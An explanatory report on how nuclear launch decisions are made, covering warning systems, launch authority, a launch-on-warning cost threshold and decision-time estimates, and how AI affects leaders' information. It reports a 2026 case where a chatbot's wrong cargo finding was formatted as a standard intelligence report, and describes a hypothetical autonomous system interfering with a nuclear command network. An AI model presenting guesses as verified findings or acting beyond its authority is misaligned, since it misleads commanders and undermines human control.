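# What leaders need to decide rationally about nuclear use: time, information, situational awareness, knowledge of intent and trust

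## How does a warning of nuclear attack reach the person who decides?

Nuclear decision-making is how a state's leaders decide whether, when and against which targets to use nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. In most of these states, one person or a handful of people would decide, and in a crisis they know little beyond what they get from sensors, analysts and advisers. Whether they can judge soundly depends on five conditions: time to think, evidence about what is happening, an accurate overall picture (situational awareness), some understanding of what the adversary intends, and well-founded trust in their sources. Artificial intelligence now affects all five conditions, and some of its uses improve them.

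### Deterrence and the fear of being disarmed

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, define deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that retaliation would have unacceptable consequences for any aggressor. The threat works only if the victim could still strike back after being attacked, an ability called second-strike capability. The United States spreads its weapons across missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers partly to preserve this capability. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, but silos are at known locations and their missiles can't be moved out of the way.

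Crisis stability means that neither of two rivals gains by striking first, even when war seems near. It exists when both are sure they could retaliate. If each could destroy most of the other's weapons by striking first, each would have a reason to do so in a crisis, and to fear that the other was thinking the same.

Missiles in silos are vulnerable to attack, so a state may plan to launch on warning, which means firing them on signs of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false warning could lead the state to launch when no attack is under way. The United States keeps the option, but *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, reports that US policy under several administrations has been not to rely on it.

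### From satellite to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The American system has about 250 separate parts, accumulated since the 1950s. It must ensure that a president's launch order always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one, though each requirement makes the other harder to meet.

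The first warning comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then detect the missile in mid-flight and track it. Using both systems follows a rule called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 explains that under this rule, an attack assessment draws on two independent sources that work by different physical principles. A fault or unusual light that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way.

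Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe how software raises an alert when the readings cross preset thresholds. Human analysts then estimate the size of the attack and judge how likely the warning is to be true given the international situation. Beliefs about the political situation therefore affect the assessment before anyone senior hears of the warning. For example, analysts will interpret a launch signal differently in a quiet week than in the middle of a war.

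The next step is a conference over dedicated communication links. Officers and advisers usually confer first without the president, and many calls end there because they conclude that the alarm was false or the event harmless. Only the gravest cases reach the president, who joins a call with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the attack and set out the options. When Chambers and colleagues wrote, the president would have been briefed by voice or video call, without the visual aids that are routine in a hurricane briefing, for example. The Air Force was leading work on a display tool at the time.

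The president's options come largely from plans prepared in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", that reportedly contains a book of these options. If time allows, the president can ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, for others. To give an order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The Pentagon and STRATCOM then send coded messages to silos, bombers and submarines. Aircraft can relay the messages if the ground stations are gone.

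If a missile is fired from Russia, all of this has to happen within about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the president gets fewer than ten of them. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted in the Congressional Research Service's overview of launch authority, called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness." Chambers and colleagues argue that leaders go back and forth between working out what has happened and working out what to do, rather than moving straight from alarm to launch as is usually assumed, and that a president may always decline to act and wait for more information. This accurately describes the rules, but the same study found that most of the people likely to advise a president at such a time had had minimal exposure to the process, and an unrehearsed group in a hurry will probably rely on whatever options the prepared plans offer.

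### Who holds the authority

In the United States, nobody can veto the president's order to use nuclear weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is in the "chain of communication" for a launch, as General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021, but not in the chain of command. Officers must follow legal orders. The Congressional Research Service judges that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The Service derives the president's sole authority from the Constitution, while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it mostly to policy tradition, starting with a 1948 National Security Council paper.

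Who decides is less certain in some of the other nuclear-armed states. The British and French governments say openly that the prime minister and the president, respectively, hold the authority. The Russian president decides in Russia, though outsiders disagree about whether an order also needs the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. India has a Political Council under the prime minister, supported by an Executive Council. Pakistan's prime minister leads its National Command Authority, yet Saltini and colleagues describe that body's military-run Strategic Plans Division as the authority on nuclear matters in law and in fact, which is hard to reconcile with civilian leadership. In China, control lies with the Communist Party leadership and the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping, but how they would reach a decision is not public. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong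 Un all decisive powers and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system, but outsiders do not know whether any machinery exists to carry that out. Outsiders can only infer what Israel's arrangements are.

### Four different decisions

The American nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) developed around one scenario, a massive Soviet attack, and Chambers and colleagues think it is still best suited to that. But a leader could face at least four kinds of decision, which require different knowledge.

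Launching on warning is the most hurried decision. The leader needs to know above all whether the attack is real, and must rely on sensors because nothing has exploded yet. The pressure to launch quickly depends on the scale of the attack. If the incoming warheads threatened only a few silos, hundreds of other land-based missiles would survive, along with the submarines and bombers, so there would be little reason to rush. A president would feel strong pressure only if a huge strike looked likely to succeed, or if a strike on the command system made him doubt that he would live to give an order later. Chambers and colleagues rate the all-out strike as the least likely of the extreme cases they examined and the one with the worst consequences.

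Once warheads have landed, it is clear that there was an attack, but a president deciding on retaliation still has to find out what the attacker wanted, what forces remain on each side and how allies are reacting. Warning sensors help little with this because they can only show where a missile came from and where it fell. The rest has to come from intelligence, field reports and diplomacy, over hours or days. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues thought the United States was most likely to use nuclear weapons in reply to a limited nuclear strike in a regional war.

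A state may also use nuclear weapons first, in a war that has so far been conventional. The United States has never ruled this out, and its law does not bar a president from ordering it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on STRATCOM quotes the Pentagon's 2024 definition of a "strategic attack", which includes some non-nuclear attacks with very grave effects. When a state considers first use, time pressure comes from the war rather than from incoming missiles. For instance, intelligence may indicate that North Korea is about to move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons, after which they would be much harder to hit. The decision then depends on a guess about what the other side will do if left alone, and sensors are of little help in predicting that.

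Raising alert levels is a milder step, since it kills nobody and can be undone. American bombers do not stand ready day to day, so in a crisis a president might order them prepared and send more submarines to sea. This makes the forces harder to destroy, which eases the pressure to launch on warning. But intelligence analysts watch for movements of nuclear forces as a sign of coming attack, so the other side may mistake these precautions for preparations to strike.

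### Three ways AI can spoil the information

AI can damage the information behind any of these decisions in three ways. They need separate names because they have different causes and mostly different remedies.

One risk is that people use AI to fabricate evidence, such as a deepfake (a fabricated or altered recording) of a leader announcing mobilisation, forged documents, or a flood of invented eyewitness accounts. The adversary might do this, or a third party hoping to start a conflict. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could also disrupt the warning system's sensor data or orders, and that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) while appearing to come from someone else. But corrupting a satellite feed and a radar track so that they agree would be far harder than faking a speech. It would be easier to distort the political context that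 analysts use to judge whether a warning is plausible.

The second is error in a state's own AI tools, with no deceiver involved. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the cargo, and the chatbot had combined open sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, so commanders received a guess that looked like the documents they were used to trusting. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* takes this account from CNN, which relied on four unnamed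 sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites intelligence experts from the same CNN report, who said the US government has no single standard for checking what such tools produce.

The third is pace. Events may move too fast for anyone to check or think, even when every item of information is correct. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an article in an Emirati newspaper, summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on more than a hundred Chinese studies. The investigation's main finding was that Chinese researchers fear American AI could find and target China's missiles so quickly that Beijing would have to choose between launching on warning and losing its arsenal. These fears do not show that the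 United States can do this, but they may be enough to harm crisis stability if they persuade Beijing to ready its missiles for faster launch. AI acting on its own could also leave leaders too little time. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, US and Chinese experts describe an autonomous system that interferes with a nuclear command network and gives leaders in the other capital only minutes to work out whether a government ordered it.

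### Where AI is already in use

Public knowledge of AI in American NC3 rests on a few programmes and a good deal of inference. Automation itself is old. Software already merges sensor feeds, characterises threats, tracks the readiness of forces and, once a human has decided to launch, composes the launch messages. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the incoming data. She also lists two newer projects. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a plan for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to spot threats. Both are development efforts, and neither establishes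 that the operational warning chain now includes a machine-learning model.

Informed observers disagree about how far advanced AI is being integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was under way. They cited STRATCOM's statement that AI would be "central" to modernising NC3, and agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models with the nuclear weapons laboratories. The agreements are weak evidence, because those laboratories design and maintain weapons but do not run the command system. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in the cybersecurity of NC3.

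The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because much of what reaches a president in a nuclear crisis comes from outside NC3. Many of the same satellites, networks and analysts also serve conventional war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, places the main exposure there, in intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and decision support, where AI can influence how leaders read a warning without touching the launch process. Philip Reiner, who co-wrote the 2025 primer with Saltini, went further in the New York Times investigation. He said that no state has handed the launch button to AI, but that AI systems now shape all the information behind a launch decision. The public record doesn't support "all", but the Chinese ship shows that AI can cause trouble even if it shapes only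 some of that information.

The United States and China have both stated that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither has published which warning or analysis tools contain AI, how often those tools err, or what operators do when a tool's output conflicts with sensor data. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House until the end of the Biden administration, described the way each military is integrating AI as "a well-kept secret" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Even less is public about Russia, Pakistan and North Korea.

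## What does it mean to decide rationally about nuclear use?

A decision is rational if it makes sense given what the person deciding knew and wanted at the time. It can still turn out badly if the evidence was misleading. Leaders can also avoid nuclear war by luck, so its absence since 1945 doesn't show that they have decided well. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, argue that India, Pakistan and North Korea have so far avoided escalation largely through luck.

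Scholars disagree about what makes a decision rational. Much formal work on deterrence uses expected utility: the leader gives each possible outcome a value, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023), in *How States Think*, instead judge the decision process. They consider a state rational if its leaders rely on credible theories of how the world works and deliberate before deciding, and they conclude that most states meet this standard most of the time. According to Lawfare's review of the book, this deliberation must combine the views of individual policymakers. A president who orders a launch alone, within minutes, might therefore choose the option with the highest expected value and still not meet Mearsheimer and Rosato's standard.

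Some evidence suggests that sound procedure leads to better results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined presidential decisions in 19 crises for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, to test whether better procedure goes with better outcomes. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined their best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He found that their sources looked incomplete in light of newer evidence, and questioned both their conclusions and how they graded procedure. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and had 21 experts rate the outcomes. Outcomes were related to both the structure of the deciding group and its handling of information, but very little to features of the situation.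 These are correlations in a few dozen cases, and foreign-policy decisions seldom have to be made within minutes.

### When launching on warning pays

Expected-cost reasoning is the simpler standard to work with, because it shows exactly where each piece of knowledge enters. Suppose a warning arrives and the leader must either launch now or wait. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. If it isn't, launching starts a nuclear war, and C is the harm that this causes. If the attack is real, waiting forfeits whatever an early launch would have saved, and B is the size of that loss. On average, launching costs (1 − p) × C and waiting costs p × B. Launching is the better choice only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

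p > C / (B + C)

B covers only the difference between launching now and retaliating later, which is mainly the value of the missiles that the attack would destroy in their silos. It doesn't include the damage that the enemy's warheads will do, because they are already in flight and launching doesn't stop them.

If C is 100 and B is 1, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. If B is 25, the threshold falls to 100/125, or 80%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so the leader has to judge how many times worse it would be to start a nuclear war by mistake than to retaliate late, but does not have to put an absolute value on the war.

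Suppose the leader thinks a warning is 90% likely to be true. Launching has an expected loss of 10 whether B is 1 or 25. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.9 if B is 1, and 22.5 if B is 25. Two leaders with the same evidence and the same dread of starting a war by mistake should therefore make opposite choices if only one of them has forces that would survive an attack.

Doctors use the same rule. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the launch threshold with its numerator and denominator divided by C. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and needs quick action, but wants near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.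 A state with survivable forces, like the doctor considering chemotherapy, has reason to want near certainty before it launches.

B looks small for the United States. In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated four sizes of Russian attack on the 400 American missile silos. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and assumed that every Russian missile worked perfectly. About 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack, and about 102 survived an attack with every ballistic missile Russia has deployed. The United States would also have around 1,000 warheads on submarines.

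Montoya and Kemp then compare what the missiles could do in each case. If the United States launched all 400 on warning, it would need about 300 of them to hit Russia's own missile forces, leaving 100 for other targets. An all-out Russian attack would use up those forces, so the 102 surviving American missiles could cover the other targets about as well. The comparison holds less well for smaller attacks, because Russia would still have missiles worth hitting and the United States would have fewer silo missiles to hit them with. Even so, that disadvantage is tiny compared with the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

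B is higher for a state with a small arsenal that an enemy might find and destroy. Narang and Sagan think China and North Korea may doubt whether their forces would survive an American strike, and that Pakistan may have the same doubt about an Indian strike. B is also higher if an attack could disable the state's command system.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out the same threshold for a related decision, whether Soviet leaders would prefer an all-out first strike to waiting. He called it the "critical risk", the probability of an American attack at which they would be indifferent between the two. It equals the loss from striking rather than staying at peace, divided by the loss from being struck rather than staying at peace, or C / (B + C) in the notation used here. B is larger for a first strike than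 for launching on warning, because a first strike might destroy the enemy's missiles before they take off.

Ellsberg concluded that vulnerable American weapons endangered the United States itself. They made a Soviet first strike more attractive, which lowered the Soviet threshold for striking, possibly so far that a strike could look rational on the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces. His example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing missiles in Europe. They would have added little to American retaliation, since Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning. But they would have improved an American first strike, and the added threat would have given Moscow less reason to wait. Submarines, hardened silos and mobile missiles made a Soviet first strike less attractive.

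One state's weapons therefore help set another state's threshold. If Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI can find their missiles, B rises for them and their threshold falls, even if every Chinese sensor works perfectly and nobody has faked anything. Making forces harder to destroy lowers B but can create other risks. Narang and Sagan quote the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who warned in 1958 that increased alertness, dispersal and mobility make a deliberate attack less likely but somewhat increase the risk of an unintended war.

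### What each condition supplies

The threshold is only as good as the estimates of p, B and C, and the five conditions determine how good those estimates are.

Information about what is happening gives leaders evidence for estimating p. The economist Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given outlay, reducing one generally increases the other. Without any evidence, a leader has only their estimate of p from before the alarm. A later section works through how far a given piece of evidence should move that estimate.

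A leader needs situational awareness to estimate B and C. B depends on how many of the leader's own weapons the attack threatens, how many would survive, and whether the command system would still work. C depends on how the other side would respond to a mistaken launch. Even with excellent evidence that missiles are coming, a leader could make a serious mistake by interpreting a strike on a few silos as an attempt to destroy the whole arsenal.

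Knowledge of the adversary's intent affects all three quantities. An alarm is less believable if the supposed attacker has no reason to attack, so intent affects p before any sensor reading arrives. It affects B and C because an adversary who means to stop after one limited strike poses a different problem from one who means to fight on. Intent is also hard to determine because it depends partly on what the adversary believes about you. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether this could lead two rational players to war, with each fearing an attack because the other might fear one, until a small initial probability of attack grew into a large one.

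Trust determines how much weight each report deserves. Suppose a leader who has seen the alarm still thinks there is a 2% chance that a fault or deception caused it and that no attack is under way. Then p can't be higher than 98%. If the threshold is 99%, the leader should not launch, however many missiles the display shows. When B is small, a little doubt about the source is enough to rule out launching. Too little trust is also a mistake, and a more serious one for a state whose weapons would not survive an attack.

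Time lets the leader do all this, and it also allows a choice the formula omits, which is to put off the decision and look again. Delay keeps open options that a launch would close, since nobody can take back the decision to launch. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) includes the choice to wait in a model of an intelligence analyst deciding when to raise an alert. Waiting brings more evidence, but an alert that comes too late to act on counts as missed. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how leaders who cannot resolve a nuclear warning before the deadline have to decide while still uncertain.

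The formula applies only to the decision to launch on warning. For a state deciding how to respond after warheads have exploded, p is practically 1, and a state considering first use may have no warning to assess. Both decisions therefore depend less on sensors and more on intent.

### Where the list comes from

The closest published match to these five conditions is in *Fake News, Real Missiles*, an Uttryck Magazine article about deepfakes and deterrence. It says rational cost-benefit calculation requires adequate time and information, awareness of the operational environment, knowledge of the adversary's intent and red lines, and trust in information. The article does not derive this list.

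Similar lists had already appeared in work on new military technology. The European Leadership Network's *Pilot Workshop Report 1* (2021) came out of a worst-case exercise with former nuclear decision-makers and serving officials. It concluded that new technologies would affect a leader's ability to manage, absorb, interpret, trust and verify information before a nuclear decision. The European Leadership Network (2022) later listed the ability to assess the situation, deliberate and manage one's own forces, and noted that the same technologies could encourage restraint in some scenarios.

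Much of this thinking grew out of research on social media. *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020) asked how a nuclear state should treat a flood of posts, some accurate and some planted to mislead its warning system, when its commanders may have only minutes. *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020) imagined the Cuban missile crisis with today's media. Amateur analysts might have spotted the Soviet missiles in commercial satellite pictures and published the discovery four days before President Kennedy learned of it, and he might not have had days to deliberate in private. *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem* (Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr, 2020) adds that crisis stability assumes rational actors who can understand their environment, and that having more information doesn't mean interpreting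 it correctly.

Jablanski and colleagues trace the underlying worry to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in the 1980s that deterrence often fails because leaders misperceive each other's intentions and capabilities. Deepfakes and opaque software are new sources of such misperception.

### Are they really preconditions?

A leader who lacks one of these five things can still decide rationally, so they aren't preconditions in the strict sense. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains the standard approach, Bayesian decision theory, in which the best action under uncertainty is the one with the lowest expected cost. A leader can apply that rule even with poor information. Suppose B is 1 and the leader can't tell whether p is nearer 20% or 80%. Both figures are well below 99%, so the rational choice is to wait, and better information within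 that range wouldn't change that choice.

With B at 25, the threshold is 80%. If the leader knows only that p is between 60% and 95%, launching could be right or disastrously wrong, so the missing information matters a great deal. How fully each of the five conditions must hold therefore depends on whether improving it could change the choice. A state with survivable forces needs less of all five.

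Time, information, situational awareness, knowledge of intent and trust are not sufficient for a rational decision. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) observe that leaders and experts tend to talk as if all the information needed for a fully informed decision existed. Often it doesn't, and even a well-informed decision can be mistaken. A leader could also have every fact right and still care too little about the people who would die.

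Improving one condition can worsen another. Checking a report, for example, can improve a leader's information but takes minutes the leader may need for something else. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies* programme warns that AI and related systems may improve speed and situational awareness while shortening the time for decisions.

The worst case is probably one in which a leader doesn't realise that a condition has failed. A leader who knows that the evidence is weak can lower their estimate of p and wait. The American commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship in 2026 had no sign that their evidence was weak.

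### Limited minds and very large numbers

People don't reason the way the formula requires. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in the 1950s that people have too little time, attention and computing power to compare every option, so they search only until they find one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. A president with a few minutes and a book of prepared options will probably choose in much the same way, which gives the people who prepared the options great influence over the decision.

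But a government can do much of the calculation years in advance. If B is small, hardly any warning could justify a launch before the first explosion, and the government can adopt that as a rule in peacetime so that the president doesn't have to work out a threshold during an alarm. A fixed rule is a sensible response to bounded rationality as long as someone checks that its assumptions still hold, especially that enough weapons would survive.

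Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that Cold War theorists reduced reason to rules that a machine could follow without understanding the problem, and that this made preparing to fight a nuclear war seem sensible. The threshold formula is open to the first complaint, since it doesn't measure how bad a nuclear war would be, and a leader who sets C too low will get a reckless answer even if the arithmetic is correct. The second complaint applies less well, because with any serious estimate of C and a secure second strike, the formula favours restraint. Ellsberg called his own model at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

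Some people hope AI could make better decisions than a frightened human. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the optimists' case that AI could process warning data quickly enough to reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but notes that very few scholars favour automating the decision to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that handing decisions to AI might make them more rational. It also cites the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume that actors are rational might have made mistakes during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

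Psychologists argue that people also misjudge the costs themselves. Jablanski and colleagues summarise work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin on why leaders would find it hard to decide rationally about nuclear use. One reason is psychic numbing, in which people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Another is that people focused on a single overriding goal, such as defending the country, can lose sight of the consequences. People under time pressure also tend to rely on fast, intuitive judgement, which works well in daily life but badly in an unfamiliar catastrophe. Slower thinking doesn't fully solve the problem, because attitudes that people don't know they hold can lead them to considered decisions that violate their own values.

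Numbing would probably make a launch more likely. Suppose the right values are C = 100 and B = 1, but the leader feels C as only 10. The threshold then falls from 99% to about 91%. This happens because numbing shrinks larger numbers by a greater proportion, and C is much larger than B. If it shrank both by the same proportion, the threshold would not change. Favouring one's own side has a similar effect, because many of those killed by a mistaken launch would be foreigners.

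No experiment can reproduce a real launch decision, so nobody knows how strongly these effects would influence a president. There is also some evidence that time helps. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr note that both Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reacted aggressively at first in 1962 but came to prefer more cautious approaches, despite pressure from more hawkish advisers or partners.

Unal and colleagues distinguish bias, which pushes judgements in a consistent direction, from noise, the random variation between people's judgements of the same facts. An analyst who reads every new report as confirming an attack is biased. If two equally qualified duty officers see the same screen and only one alerts a superior, the system is noisy. Unal and colleagues recommend checklists, training and audits that measure how much expert judgements vary. They also point out that neither bias nor noise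 necessarily makes people more aggressive, so the errors won't always favour launching.

The study gives intuition a larger role than the formula does. Experts' hunches are generally better than other people's because they come from recognising familiar patterns, and the study's cases include officers who said they held back because of a gut feeling. This supports keeping experienced people in the warning chain more than it supports trusting a leader's instinct, since no living leader has learned the pattern by experiencing a nuclear attack.

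The study's broadest criticism is that nuclear policy is a "wicked problem", meaning one where the people involved can't agree on what the problem is, there is no final test of a solution, and trial and error isn't an option. The launch formula assumes that someone has already defined the problem correctly, with only two possibilities, a real attack or a false alarm. Montoya and Kemp describe a third possibility, in which Russia accidentally launches an unarmed missile from a base that it uses for flight tests and that also houses some of its nuclear missiles. Satellites and radar can't distinguish an unarmed missile from an armed one. It is easy to add more possibilities to the model, but only after someone has thought of them.

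### Organisations and their routines

Much of the decision takes place before the leader hears anything, though the discussion so far has treated it as one person's. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that large organisations run on routines and pursue their own interests, so dangerous accidents can happen even when everyone at the top wants to avoid them. An organisation may fail to report an embarrassing error, or carry out a standard procedure that looks threatening to another country.

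The five conditions still apply, but warning crews, analysts and planners have to meet them too, because they all contribute to the leader's estimates. A leader who reasons perfectly from their mistakes will still be wrong. Narang and Sagan expect newer nuclear states to have more trouble with this, since many have less money, less domestic stability and less mature organisations than the first nuclear powers. They worry most about dictators who face few checks and whose motives may be personal. Such a leader might use different values of B and C from the ones the country's people would choose, even if the government had good sensors and plenty of time.

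### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's work suggests that meeting the conditions too well could weaken deterrence. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. In his chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", Schelling argued that a state can make a more believable threat by taking steps that raise the risk of war without fully controlling whether war breaks out. The adversary then only has to believe that the situation might get out of hand, even if it doubts that anyone would choose catastrophe.

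Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists manipulating risk as one of three ways to make a threat credible, along with limiting one's own freedom of action and changing one's future payoffs. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr go further, arguing that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if there were no risk of a crisis turning nuclear. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

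Irrationality still doesn't help once a warning has arrived. Schelling's state chooses beforehand, and perhaps rationally, to give up some control because of the effect on the adversary. If deterrence fails or an alarm is false, that effect no longer helps, and the leader still needs a good estimate of p. The strategy also depends on the adversary noticing the risk and responding with caution, and Ellsberg's model shows why it might do the reverse. A government that thinks its rival may lose control has to raise its estimate of the chance of being attacked. If its forces are vulnerable, that increase could be enough to make striking first look better than waiting.

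## How much time do leaders have?

A leader's decision window is the missile's flight time minus the time needed to detect and assess the attack, brief the leader and send orders. Outsiders can calculate flight times fairly well from physics, but governments keep most of the other steps secret. Published estimates of an American president's window in a large Russian attack range from two minutes to nearly ten.

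### Thirty minutes from Russia

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timetable for an attack with land-based Russian missiles. The timetable is a reconstruction by Bruce Blair, an expert on American nuclear command, not an official document.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
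| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and get advisers on the line |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars confirm the attack (minutes 10–15) |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
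| 22–27 | The silo missiles launch |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The president gets about seven minutes to deliberate, and procedure takes the other 20 minutes. The radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, so a president who waits for evidence from a second kind of sensor could have only two minutes left to deliberate.

Other estimates are both higher and lower than Blair's. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect the president to have less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. Much larger estimates usually cover more than the decision itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* subtracts only the launch procedures, which take two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarines. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes for detection, assessment and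 briefing as well as the decision.

The declassified record supports one of the steps, the time between decision and launch. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) cites a 1975 RAND report that found Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. Blair allows ten minutes between the decision and the last launch. If the whole force could match the RAND figure, a president could wait until about minute 20 to decide, which would lengthen the decision window from seven minutes to ten.

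The deadline applies only if the president wants to fire the silo missiles before Russian warheads reach them. In Blair's timetable, American submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first warheads have landed, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the prompt-launch option also argue that advisers today would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

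### Fifteen minutes or less from a submarine

A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates about 10 minutes if the missile flies on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and therefore shorter.

Blair's procedures don't fit within either figure. They take ten minutes before the president starts to deliberate and another ten between the order and the last silo launch, five minutes more than a 15-minute flight allows. Counting only to the first silo launch removes the shortfall but still leaves no time to deliberate.

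Submarine missiles on depressed trajectories have had limited ability to destroy silos. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated that the American and former Soviet missiles of the time could hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away on these trajectories, but would have needed warheads that could steer during descent to hit hardened targets. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA judged that Moscow might move a few submarines closer to the United States but would probably still fire on standard trajectories.

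The president and the command system are easier targets than silos, and Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Blair thinks stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight, so leaders may get no warning at all.

### India and Pakistan

Between India and Pakistan, even ordinary ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a leader to deliberate. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates flight times as short as 300 seconds. It finds that radars and infrared satellites would at best give enough warning to confirm that the signals were genuine, so any response before impact would have to be predetermined and automatic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the flight time at about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile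 to New Delhi and under six for an Indian Pralay to Islamabad. It considers a warning extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile landed.

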